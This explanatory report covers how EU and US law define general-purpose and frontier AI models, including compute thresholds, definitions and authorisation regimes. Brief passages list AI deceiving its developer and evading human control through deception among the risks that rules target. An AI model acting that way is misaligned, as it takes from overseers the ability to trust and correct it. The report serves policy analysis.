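# Defining and Authorising General-Purpose AI Models: Regulated Objects, Catalogues, Licences and Permits

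## Why general-purpose models are hard to regulate as products

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms can build it into many products. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, was the first law to cover AI as a whole. Kaminski and Selbst (2026) trace its core to Europe's product safety rules, which bind the manufacturer of a defined article before the article goes on sale. Those rules presuppose a regulated object, meaning a thing to which the legal duty attaches, and general-purpose models fit that description poorly.

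A medicines regulator approves a named substance, at a stated strength, for stated conditions, and one company holds the approval. A car manufacturer submits a type of car for approval, including its brakes, lights and emissions, and then certifies that each car it builds matches the type. In both cases the regulated object is clear, because the product has a stated use, a fixed specification and an identifiable maker. Doctors may prescribe drugs for unlisted conditions and car owners may fit new exhausts, but the regulator can compare these changes with what it approved.

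European law relies most on a product's stated use, or "intended purpose". Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, give the example of geotextiles, permeable fabrics that engineers use to reinforce or drain ground. The same fabric must meet different technical standards depending on whether the maker sells it for roads or for dams. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony because it was two centimetres over the height limit for the competitions the buyer wanted it for.

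### What a general-purpose model lacks

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in June 2020, had no intended purpose in this sense because of how developers train such models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) describes self-supervised training, in which the developer hides words in a vast body of text and trains the model to supply them. Although the model is trained only to fill these gaps, it can also draft a contract or debug a program.

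General-purpose models are harder to test than programs built for one task. The developer of a program that screens job applications can hold back some past cases with known outcomes and count how often the program gets them right. This test has a clear target and a limited range of inputs, and others can reproduce it. For a general-purpose model, the tester has to choose the tasks, and Wang and colleagues find the link between benchmark scores and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous".

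In one respect, a model can be specified more exactly than any drug, because anyone who holds the file of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, can copy it without error. But the model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and attached software, and on how much computing power the operator spends on each answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, does better on many tasks when it has longer to work on them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) raises this as an objection to any rule based only on the model.

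It is usually clear which firm originally trained a general-purpose model. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on a system. The maker is harder to identify once another firm has modified the model. Under the component-parts doctrine in American product-liability law, a supplier is generally liable for harm only if its component was defective or it took a substantial part in building the component into the larger product. The doctrine assumes that a court can distinguish the component from the product. Wang and colleagues observe that fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data, changes the component itself, so nobody can cleanly separate one firm's contribution from another's.

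They conclude that regulators should generally target applications and their consequences, and regulate the technical properties of models only as a last resort. They accept such rules where rules on use are impractical, where the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and where the benefits outweigh the harms. This exception may be wider than it looks. Discrimination in hiring depends on the employer, the applicants and how staff read a score, so a rule on the model would miss most of it. Help in making a biological weapon depends much less on the setting, because any product that passes on the model's answers unfiltered can provide it. The case against regulating the model is therefore strong for hiring but much weaker for weapons.

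### Five candidate objects

Koonin (2026) complains that calls for regulation conflate the use of AI systems within a country with the development of ever more capable ones at the global frontier. Drafters need a finer division, because a legal duty could attach to any of five things.

**Weights** are a file. People can copy, steal, export or delete them, so they suit rules on security and export.

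*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a **model** as its trained parameters together with its architecture, which specifies how those parameters turn an input into an output. The paper then classifies the other parts of a modern language model by whether training produced them. An adapter, a small set of extra trained weights that a developer attaches to a frozen model, belongs to the model. An operator's standing instructions (the "system prompt") and a database that the model uses while answering do not. Filters on inputs and outputs are a doubtful case, since some are trained and some are simple rules.

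A **system** is one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration that joins them. ChatGPT is a system.

**Remote access** is a service. The customer sends a request to the developer's servers, usually through an application programming interface (API), and receives an answer, while the weights stay on those servers. The developer can withdraw this access at any time, whereas nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded.

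Ball and Ramakrishnan want frontier rules to apply to **developers**, meaning companies above some threshold, such as a level of annual spending on AI research. Such rules could cover conduct that is not a property of any model, such as how a firm guards its algorithmic secrets.

Official texts do not clearly distinguish AI models from AI systems. Sun and colleagues collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", and traced most of the definitions in laws and standards to the OECD. The OECD's 2024 memorandum describes a model variously as a component of a system, a representation of something and a function from inputs to outputs. Companies also use the terms inconsistently. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, while Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers safety filters that are part of the product rather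 than the model.

The choice of regulated object can decide who is liable and whether a remedy works. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them rather than the underlying model because components they had added drew out the behaviour. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train its underlying model, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. The disclosures changed the system, but the data may well have remained in the model. Sun and colleagues would let firms draw the boundary between model and system by contract wherever they like, provided that somebody bears each duty.

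### One model, from training run to product

A company planning a new model may reserve chips months before it begins pre-training, the long training run on a very large body of data that gives the model its general abilities. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025 text) count the model's life from the start of pre-training.

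The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of these operations. It typically grows in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so doubling either one doubles the total. Totals are written as powers of ten, and each increase of one in the exponent, called an order of magnitude, multiplies the figure by ten. The Commission treats 10²³ FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, and the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a hundred times as much.

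A FLOP count measures a total amount, like kilometres driven, whereas operations per second measure speed. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach 10²⁵, while ten thousand such chips at full speed would need under twelve days. Some specialists also confuse the two. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the unit in training thresholds as operations "per second", as does Kutterer (2024) in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*.

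After pre-training, the company post-trains the model by fine-tuning it and using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to improve its reasoning and behaviour. Post-training once took about 1 percent of training compute. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers estimated that it took 10 to 20 percent and expected that share to grow.

A company's staff may use a model before any customer does. The AI Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the Union. A model that a company uses only for its own research seems not to be covered.

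A company can release a model as an API, a chatbot, a phone app, a public download or a copy on a customer's own machines. It then goes on training and adjusting the model. The Commission treats all of that as the life of one model so long as the same provider does the work or has it done, but concedes that the line between one model and another is hard to draw. Developers also distil models (train a small one on a large one's outputs), quantise them (store the weights less precisely) and merge the weights of several.

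If another firm downloads the model's weights and fine-tunes it for legal work, that firm has clearly made the change itself. If it sends its data through the original company's API instead, it is less clear who made the change, and the Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. A firm that adds a system prompt, a database of case law and an interface, and sells the result to solicitors, is normally the provider of a system and not of the model. But if the original company supplied the model outside the EU and clearly ruled out its use in the EU, the Commission regards the firm that brings the product into the EU as the model's provider. Unlike a car's manufacturer, a model's provider can therefore change depending on where the original company allows the model to be used.

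### The ladder of advance control

Once lawmakers have an object, they can ask more or less of people before those people act.

| Control | What the person must do | What the authority judges | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell the authority | Nothing in advance | EU providers report a model that will pass 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Registration | Enter a name and details in an official register | Whether the entry is complete | Company registers |
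| Licence for a person | Obtain consent to practise or trade | The applicant's fitness | Doctors, banks |
| Approval of a product | Obtain consent to sell an article | The article | Medicines, car types |
| Permit for an activity | Obtain consent for a particular act | The act and its conditions | Blasting with explosives |

Licences, approvals and permits are all forms of authorisation, because the applicant must wait for the authority's consent. Registration can also be binding if acting without an entry in the register is an offence. In some regimes a "filing" is only a notice, while in others the model cannot be released until the authority accepts the filing. Stricter forms of control do not always place a greater burden on an industry, since a permit that few people need may be less burdensome overall than a register that everyone must join.

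Each kind of authorisation also suits a different object. A licence suits a developer, and a permit suits an act such as training or release. Approval suits a product, so it raises all the difficulties of defining what the product is. Obligations can also apply at different times. EU providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can be before training begins.

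### How the EU came to write a chapter for models

The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended purpose. An annex listed high-risk purposes, including selecting job applicants, scoring credit and examining asylum claims. A system's purpose determined its maker's duties, including what the maker had to test. The Commission expected high-risk uses to make up no more than 5 to 15 percent of AI applications. GPT-3 had come out ten months earlier, but the proposal required suppliers of pre-trained models only to cooperate with the firms that built systems on them, as Kutterer recounts.

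The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council, tried several fixes. Slovenia, which chaired the talks in late 2021, left general-purpose AI out. France gave it a separate title in 2022 and extended some of the high-risk duties to it. The Council's position, adopted on 6 December 2022, kept that approach but left the details to a later act, and providers could still avoid these duties by forbidding high-risk uses in their terms. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT only days earlier, and the European Parliament, which was moving more slowly, had time to react. In June 2023 it voted to put duties directly on "foundation models", as they were then called, whatever their eventual use.

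Negotiators for both bodies considered compute thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP before reaching a deal on 8 December 2023. Under the deal, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and respect copyright law. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market on or after that date. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026.

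Scholars disagree about how far this departs from the original design. Boine and Rolnick, writing during the talks, compared it to fitting a square peg into a round hole, and Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call the outcome a hybrid. Kutterer sees no substantial deviation, because duties still rise with risk. They do, but the regulated object changed from a system with a purpose to a model without one. The rest of the Act still regulates systems by their intended purpose, so the loophole in that approach remains. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their policies to limit their exposure.

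A legislature can name general-purpose models as a regulated object by giving them a separate chapter. It must still decide exactly what the law covers, when a changed model becomes a new object that brings new duties for whoever changed it, and what must happen before anyone may build or release a model.

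## Legal definitions of general-purpose and frontier models

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model. A company that puts such a model on the EU market must meet the Act's documentation and copyright duties, so any phrase in the definition could decide a case, though most of the phrases exclude very few models.

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model covers only something that is an "AI model". The Act's list of definitions, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines "AI system" but not "AI model", so companies must rely on technical usage. The definition of a general-purpose AI model mentions self-supervised training on a large amount of data, but the word "including" makes this only an example, so a model trained in another way still qualifies if it is general enough.

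The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model mainly as one that displays "significant generality" and is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct ...". The Act does not specify how many tasks are required, how competently the model must perform them, or when two tasks are distinct. For example, translating French into German and German into French could count as one task or two.

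The definition covers a model whether the company offers it as a download or through an API. It requires that other firms can build the model into a variety of products, which is true of almost any model with an API. It excludes models used for research or prototyping before release.

Two recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs that guide interpretation but impose no duties, clarify the definition a little. Under recital 98, a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example.

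### The 10²³ test

Under the indicative test in the European Commission's guidelines, a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, including computer code and speech, or generate images or video from text. The Commission decided against listing the tasks a model must be able to do because it considered models' capabilities and uses too varied for a precise list. It also wanted conditions that the many companies affected could check easily.

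The Commission singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which is a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output brings. Image and video generators are narrower, but the Commission included them because they can produce varied content. The compute figure is roughly what developers use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data, so it expresses the criteria in recital 98 as a single number. After consulting on a different figure, the Commission dropped several models below 10²³ from its reference examples because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

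The compute threshold and the recital's figure of one billion parameters can give different results for the same model. For a typical language model, training compute is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. One unnamed model in the Commission's annex has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, so it exceeds the recital's figure but falls below the compute threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so it exceeds the compute threshold but falls below the recital's figure.

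The test is only indicative, so a model's actual generality can override it in either direction. A model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission's examples include models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP solely to play chess, simulate weather or generate music. The music model passes the test because it can sing lyrics and therefore generates speech, but it is still too narrow. In exceptional cases, a model below the threshold is general-purpose because it can do a wide range of tasks well.

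The final guidelines of November 2025 kept the 10²³ test and the exceptions above and below that threshold, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers*, a summary from the University of Trento. The guidelines bind nobody outside the Commission, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

EU legislators did not amend Article 3(63) in 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrites one existing definition, "safety component", and adds two for categories of smaller company. The law firm Mayer Brown still gave the threshold as 10²³ FLOP at the end of July in *EU AI Act News* (2026).

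### The American "foundation model"

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, defines a "foundation model" as an AI model that its developer trained on a broad data set and designed "for generality of output", and that is adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The model must also be available or in use in interstate or foreign commerce.

The EU definition in Article 3(63) depends on what a model can do, while two of the bill's three conditions concern what its developer did. The EU definition therefore more easily covers a model that was built for one job but turns out to be good at many others. The bill's third condition more easily covers a model fresh from pre-training, which may follow instructions too badly to perform many tasks "competently", as Article 3(63) requires, but which developers can already adapt to those tasks.

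The two definitions also differ in legal effect. In the EU, meeting the definition is enough to trigger duties. The American bill places its duties on developers of "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The three conditions in its definition of a foundation model therefore mainly exempt narrow models above that threshold, such as a very large weather simulator. Their vagueness matters less than that of Article 3(63), because few models of any kind are that large.

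The bill also uses "foundation model" in its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes information only if the public can already get it in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore could not excuse its model's advice on weapons by pointing to a rival model that gives the same advice.

Three state measures, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, also define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared them with a discussion draft Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released in June 2026, when SB 315 was still awaiting the governor's signature. The bill Obernolte introduced in July returned to the states' approach on three points where the draft had differed.

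| | State measures | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum revenue for any "frontier developer" | None | $50 million | None |
| Catastrophic harm must arise from a single incident | Yes | No | Yes |
| A model's deception of its developer can be a reportable incident | Yes | No | Yes |

The single-incident rule is the most restrictive of these. A model that helped with thousands of separate frauds would fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk even if the combined losses exceeded the bill's $1 billion threshold.

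The states differ more in the duties they impose than in the models they cover. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Illinois also requires independent audits.

### Three models under these definitions

A speech transcriber trained with 10²⁴ FLOP generates text and has ten times the compute in the Commission's indicative test. The Commission nevertheless uses this case as an example of a model outside the definition, because it can do only one thing. It is not a foundation model under the American bill either, because nobody designed it for general output. Both results are sensible. A transcriber that can also translate and summarise would be harder to classify, since neither text indicates how many extra tasks would make it general.

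A **biological sequence model** of the same size learns from DNA or protein sequences and can generate new ones. The Commission gives no example of one. It explains "language" in terms of communicating and reasoning, and the model cannot use sequences for either, although a lawyer could argue that it generates text because sequences are strings of letters. Its provider could also compare it to the weather model, which is outside the definition. The model's range of tasks is probably too narrow, even if predicting the effects of mutations and designing proteins count as distinct tasks. By US definitions, the model has a hundredth of the compute of a frontier model, and its training data is arguably not broad.

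This model could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, yet both definitions treat it much like the weather simulator. An earlier American definition, in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, would have covered it. The order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but only 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024). President Trump has since revoked the order.

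A **small distilled language model** might have 3 billion parameters and learn from 2 trillion tokens written by a much larger model. By the formula above, its training takes 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, about a third of the European Commission's figure. The Commission does not add the compute used for the larger model. If the small model can write, translate and program competently, it is still general-purpose in law, but its maker has to recognise this even though its training compute is below the Commission's figure. The small model's status is clearer when the larger model's own provider does the distilling, because the Commission normally treats the small version as part of the same model's lifecycle.

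Under the FRONTIER Act, the American bill, the small model is a foundation model but almost certainly not a frontier one. The bill counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification" of an earlier foundation model. A regulator could argue that distillation is such a modification. The usual answer would be that the small model is a new network trained from its own starting point, not a modified copy of the large one. Even so, it may have acquired many of the large model's harmful abilities.

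The EU test covers some very small, harmless models, such as the 600-million-parameter model in the Commission's annex. Their providers face paperwork, though the Act exempts open-source providers from part of it. The American threshold is a thousand times higher and covers hardly any small, harmless models, but it also excludes both the sequence model and the distilled model. If the aim is to prevent catastrophes, excluding those two models is a more serious problem than requiring some unnecessary documentation in Europe.

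### Definitions by feared traits

Some drafters define models by the particular danger they pose, because generality and size are poor guides to it. Executive Order 14110's second, broader definition was of a "dual-use foundation model", one that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

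This definition would not have closed the gaps described above. Besides the dangerous traits, it required broad training data, which may exclude the sequence model, and at least tens of billions of parameters, which excludes the distilled one. *Legal Considerations* adds that nobody can establish "high levels of performance" at dangerous tasks with nearly the certainty of a FLOP count, and that usually nobody can test for them until training is over. The order therefore based its reporting duties on the compute figures until the Department of Commerce could write its own technical conditions.

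A definition of this kind works better when the feared harm is a recognisable output. The Digital Omnibus bans AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban covers systems intended to generate such images. It also covers any system that foreseeably and reproducibly does so without significant technical modification, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. An investigator can check much of this by trying to produce the images.

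The EU ban applies to systems, which include their filters, so good safeguards take a system outside it. Safeguards made no difference under Biden's order, which applied to models, because someone who obtains a model's weights can run them without any filters.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has a much less definite target. The bill, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. A ban on a future technology needs some such list, because regulators would otherwise have to wait until the technology existed. But early signs of a future ability tend to appear in existing products, and *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published in *Reason* magazine in November 2026, argues that the bill would make current AI illegal. According to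 *Reason*, Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Whether a system does this is also a matter of degree, since a model that writes training code for human researchers is already helping to build its successor.

Sanders and Casar use "superintelligence" for a technology they want to outlaw, whereas President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 instructs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official documents other than statutes. For the order's own purposes, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the new term covers everything within the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people, such as a spam filter.

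The renaming changes nobody's legal duties, and the order leaves existing regulations and contracts as they are. Its request for a new definition could matter more. As MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the President's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to send him proposed legislative language. The adviser also had to assess whether the new definition should modify or replace the statutory one. Only Congress could enact it. If Congress rewrote the statutory definition, the change would also affect other measures that use it. The FRONTIER Act takes its meaning of "artificial intelligence" from the same section of the United States Code, so a change there would alter what can be a foundation model under the Act.

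### Statute or agency

A legislature can write a definition itself or let an agency write it. A statutory definition has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court, but Congress seldom finds time to amend one. An agency can employ specialists and revise its rules more often.

An agency that can change only the number in a definition cannot fix the definition when the measure itself fails. The measure failed in American export controls on supercomputers. In the 1990s the rules defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure stopped being useful, and *Legal Considerations* describes the controls as "ineffective at best" for several years.

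Agencies can also be slow. A federal agency must normally publish a proposed rule, accept comments and respond to them, which can take from several months to several years. White House review of important rules typically adds several months. An agency may skip some steps for good cause. In October 2023, the Department of Commerce waived a 30-day waiting period for a rule on exports of AI chips to China.

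The Supreme Court also made agency definitions easier to challenge in 2024, when *Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference. Under that doctrine, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In 2010, for example, the Department of Energy decided that "small electric motors" included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to count as small, but the court found the statute ambiguous and upheld the rule. A judge today would probably choose whichever reading seemed better. An agency that defined "frontier model" without clear permission from Congress would face the same kind of suit.

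Congress can avoid the problem by expressly giving an agency the power to define the term. A narrow grant, such as a power to update a compute threshold, may not let the agency switch to another measure. A very broad grant lets unelected officials decide which models the law covers and could provoke a constitutional challenge.

Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), leaves the definition largely to an agency. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified benchmark of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The agency can update the benchmark quickly, and developers cannot easily train a model to stay just below a threshold they cannot see. Secrecy is tolerable here because the scheme is voluntary and developers may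 ask whether a model qualifies. It would be much harder to defend in a law with penalties, because a company could break the law without being able to tell that it applied.

The EU's arrangement falls between the two. Parliament and the member states wrote Article 3(63) broadly enough to last, and the Commission can replace the 10²³ figure in its guidelines without their approval. This reduces legal certainty, because a court may disagree with the guidelines. Leaving the number to an agency still seems better than fixing it in a statute, provided that the agency publishes its test and gives reasons for changing it.

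According to the Future of Privacy Forum, California's law requires regular recommendations on updating its definitions, and New York's lets officials make rules. The FRONTIER Act is more rigid. It fixes the three conditions for a foundation model and lets a Commerce Department official raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them. The official must review the thresholds at least every two years and take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Yet those advances let developers reach the same abilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. If a later model were as dangerous as today's frontier models but used a tenth of the compute, the official could not lower the threshold until Congress passed another law.

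## Training compute as the dividing line

The AI Act presumes systemic risk starting at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the American definition of a frontier model starts at 10²⁶. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year fell below the American figure, including some of the most capable in the world.

### Counting the operations

An annex to the European Commission's guidelines offers providers two ways of estimating training compute. The hardware-based approach multiplies four numbers:

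training compute ≈ chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is a chip's average speed as a share of its peak speed. It is always well below 100 percent, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. At 40 percent utilisation, 15,000 chips that each peak at 10¹⁵ operations a second together perform 6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They reach 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in two million seconds, or about 23 days.

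The architecture-based approach is the formula already applied to small models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the next token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same total as the 23-day run.

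The Commission accepts any method if the provider believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. The true figure for this example could therefore be anywhere from 0.84 × 10²⁵ to 1.56 × 10²⁵, so an honest provider might not know which side of the line the model is on.

A company can use the architecture formula before training starts, because it chooses the number of parameters and tokens in advance. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens, which is below both lines. Multiplying by the full trillion would give 1.2 × 10²⁶ and wrongly place the model above both.

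The compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate from the architecture. The model generates many attempts at a task, the developer's software scores them, and training then uses some or all of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so the total depends on how many attempts the developer discards. Estimates based on records of chips and hours are more reliable here, though utilisation tends to be lower when a model is generating tokens.

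### What goes into the total

The AI Act's measure of training compute is cumulative. Under Recital 111, it covers all activities meant to improve a model's abilities before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by another model.

American texts differ in what they count toward training compute. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an article on California's SB 53, notes that the law's 10²⁶ threshold includes compute used for fine-tuning and later modifications. The FRONTIER Act also counts compute beyond the first training run, but it does not mention synthetic data. A developer could argue that generating such data comes before the training run and therefore does not count.

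Counting the compute used to generate training data can determine whether a model near the threshold exceeds it. Training a model with 75 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a larger model, using 500 billion parameters for each token, generated two trillion of those tokens, that took another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The European method counts both, and the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is over the threshold, although training alone is under it.

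The AI Act measures training compute in floating-point operations, whereas the American texts count "integer or floating-point operations". This difference matters little at present because developers do nearly all their training in floating-point formats. None of the texts distinguishes operations by precision, so an 8-bit multiplication counts the same as a 16-bit one, although a chip can do at least twice as many 8-bit multiplications per second.

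Because both counts are cumulative, a model can cross a threshold after its first release. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, the model becomes a frontier model under the American definitions. The rules differ when another firm does the extra training. In Europe, the outcome then depends on whether that firm used more than a third of the original compute.

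### Rebutting the European presumption

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Using more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model is only evidence of such capabilities, and the provider may rebut it.

When the provider notifies the Commission of the model, it may argue that the model, exceptionally and because of its particular characteristics, does not pose systemic risk. The Commission accepts the arguments or rejects them as insufficiently substantiated. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Act does not suspend its duties while the Commission decides.

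Benchmark results well behind those of the leading models would be the natural evidence that a model above the threshold is less capable than its training compute suggests. The company might have trained it wastefully, or on material that gave it little ability outside one field. Conversely, the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The comparison with "the most advanced" models makes the presumption easier to rebut as a model ages. A model trained in 2023 with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP was at the frontier then and is far behind it now. This is an odd result for a law about dangerous abilities, because a model that could help someone attack a power station in 2025 can still do so after better models appear, unless defences have also improved. The Act avoids part of the difficulty because the Commission has to consider systemic risk as a whole,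 but the provider of an old model still has a good argument from the text.

### The American line

The California, New York and Illinois measures are all now law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records. Unlike the European threshold, theirs is part of a definition. Whether a foundation model is a frontier model depends on whether it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, not on how capable it is. The FRONTIER Act's definition works the same way.

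In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, largely because it targeted big models whatever their risk. He then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. According to Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*, they advised legislators to consider evaluations of a model's risk and its "downstream footprint", meaning how widely people use it, as well as compute. SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, kept compute as its only test for a model and used revenue to identify the larger developers.

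### Why compute appealed to legislators

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the fullest defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that training compute correlates with a model's abilities, and that developers can calculate it early and outsiders can verify it. Capability tests can't be run until a model exists, and a company's revenue doesn't indicate what it is building.

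A compute threshold also spares small developers, because large amounts of compute are expensive. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ operations on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second takes about 70 million chip-hours, which costs roughly $140 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. A university laboratory cannot cross that threshold by accident. A company could not easily hide the run either, because it would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days and leave traces in purchase records, cloud accounts and electricity bills.

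Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute as a first filter to find the models that deserve notification and testing, not as a measure of danger. They wanted regulators to base any safeguards on the test results. Europe's presumption is close to that design because a provider can rebut it and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The American definitions have no comparable way to exclude a model above the threshold or include one below it.

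Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory Cohere For AI, made the opposing case in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She mainly objected that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models kept overtaking large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, soon outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion and was released in September 2023. By the architecture formula, Llama 3 8B also took about a fifth of the compute, 7 × 10²³ FLOP against 3.8 × 10²⁴.

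Hooker also pointed to methods that improve a model's answers without adding much training compute, such as letting it reason step by step, search a database or use tools. She concluded that the thresholds governments had written were likely to fail, and suggested adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with an index of several risk measures.

Two months after Hooker's essay, OpenAI released o1, which reasons step by step. GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute, so ranking the two models by compute would put the weaker one first. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes this to a shift towards post-training, which let OpenAI improve on GPT-4.5 with less compute. Post-training on a larger scale would have needed more experiments and more high-quality data, and OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's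 models had been beating its own at programming. Epoch expected that GPT-6 would probably use more compute again.

### The figures of late 2026

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should instead compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. A lower loss is better. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while recent models score below 0.8. Pachocki links these recent levels to the appearance of transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity.

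Loss has one clear advantage over a FLOP count, because it reflects improvements in method. Two companies may use the same compute and get very different models, and the better one will usually have the lower loss. For this reason Tenobrus, who works at the evaluation group METR and was writing in a personal capacity, considered loss a better guide than compute alone. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the remark but objects that loss leaves out everything after pre-training, and that scores depend on how each company divides text into tokens and on its choice of data. OpenAI's chart shows little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

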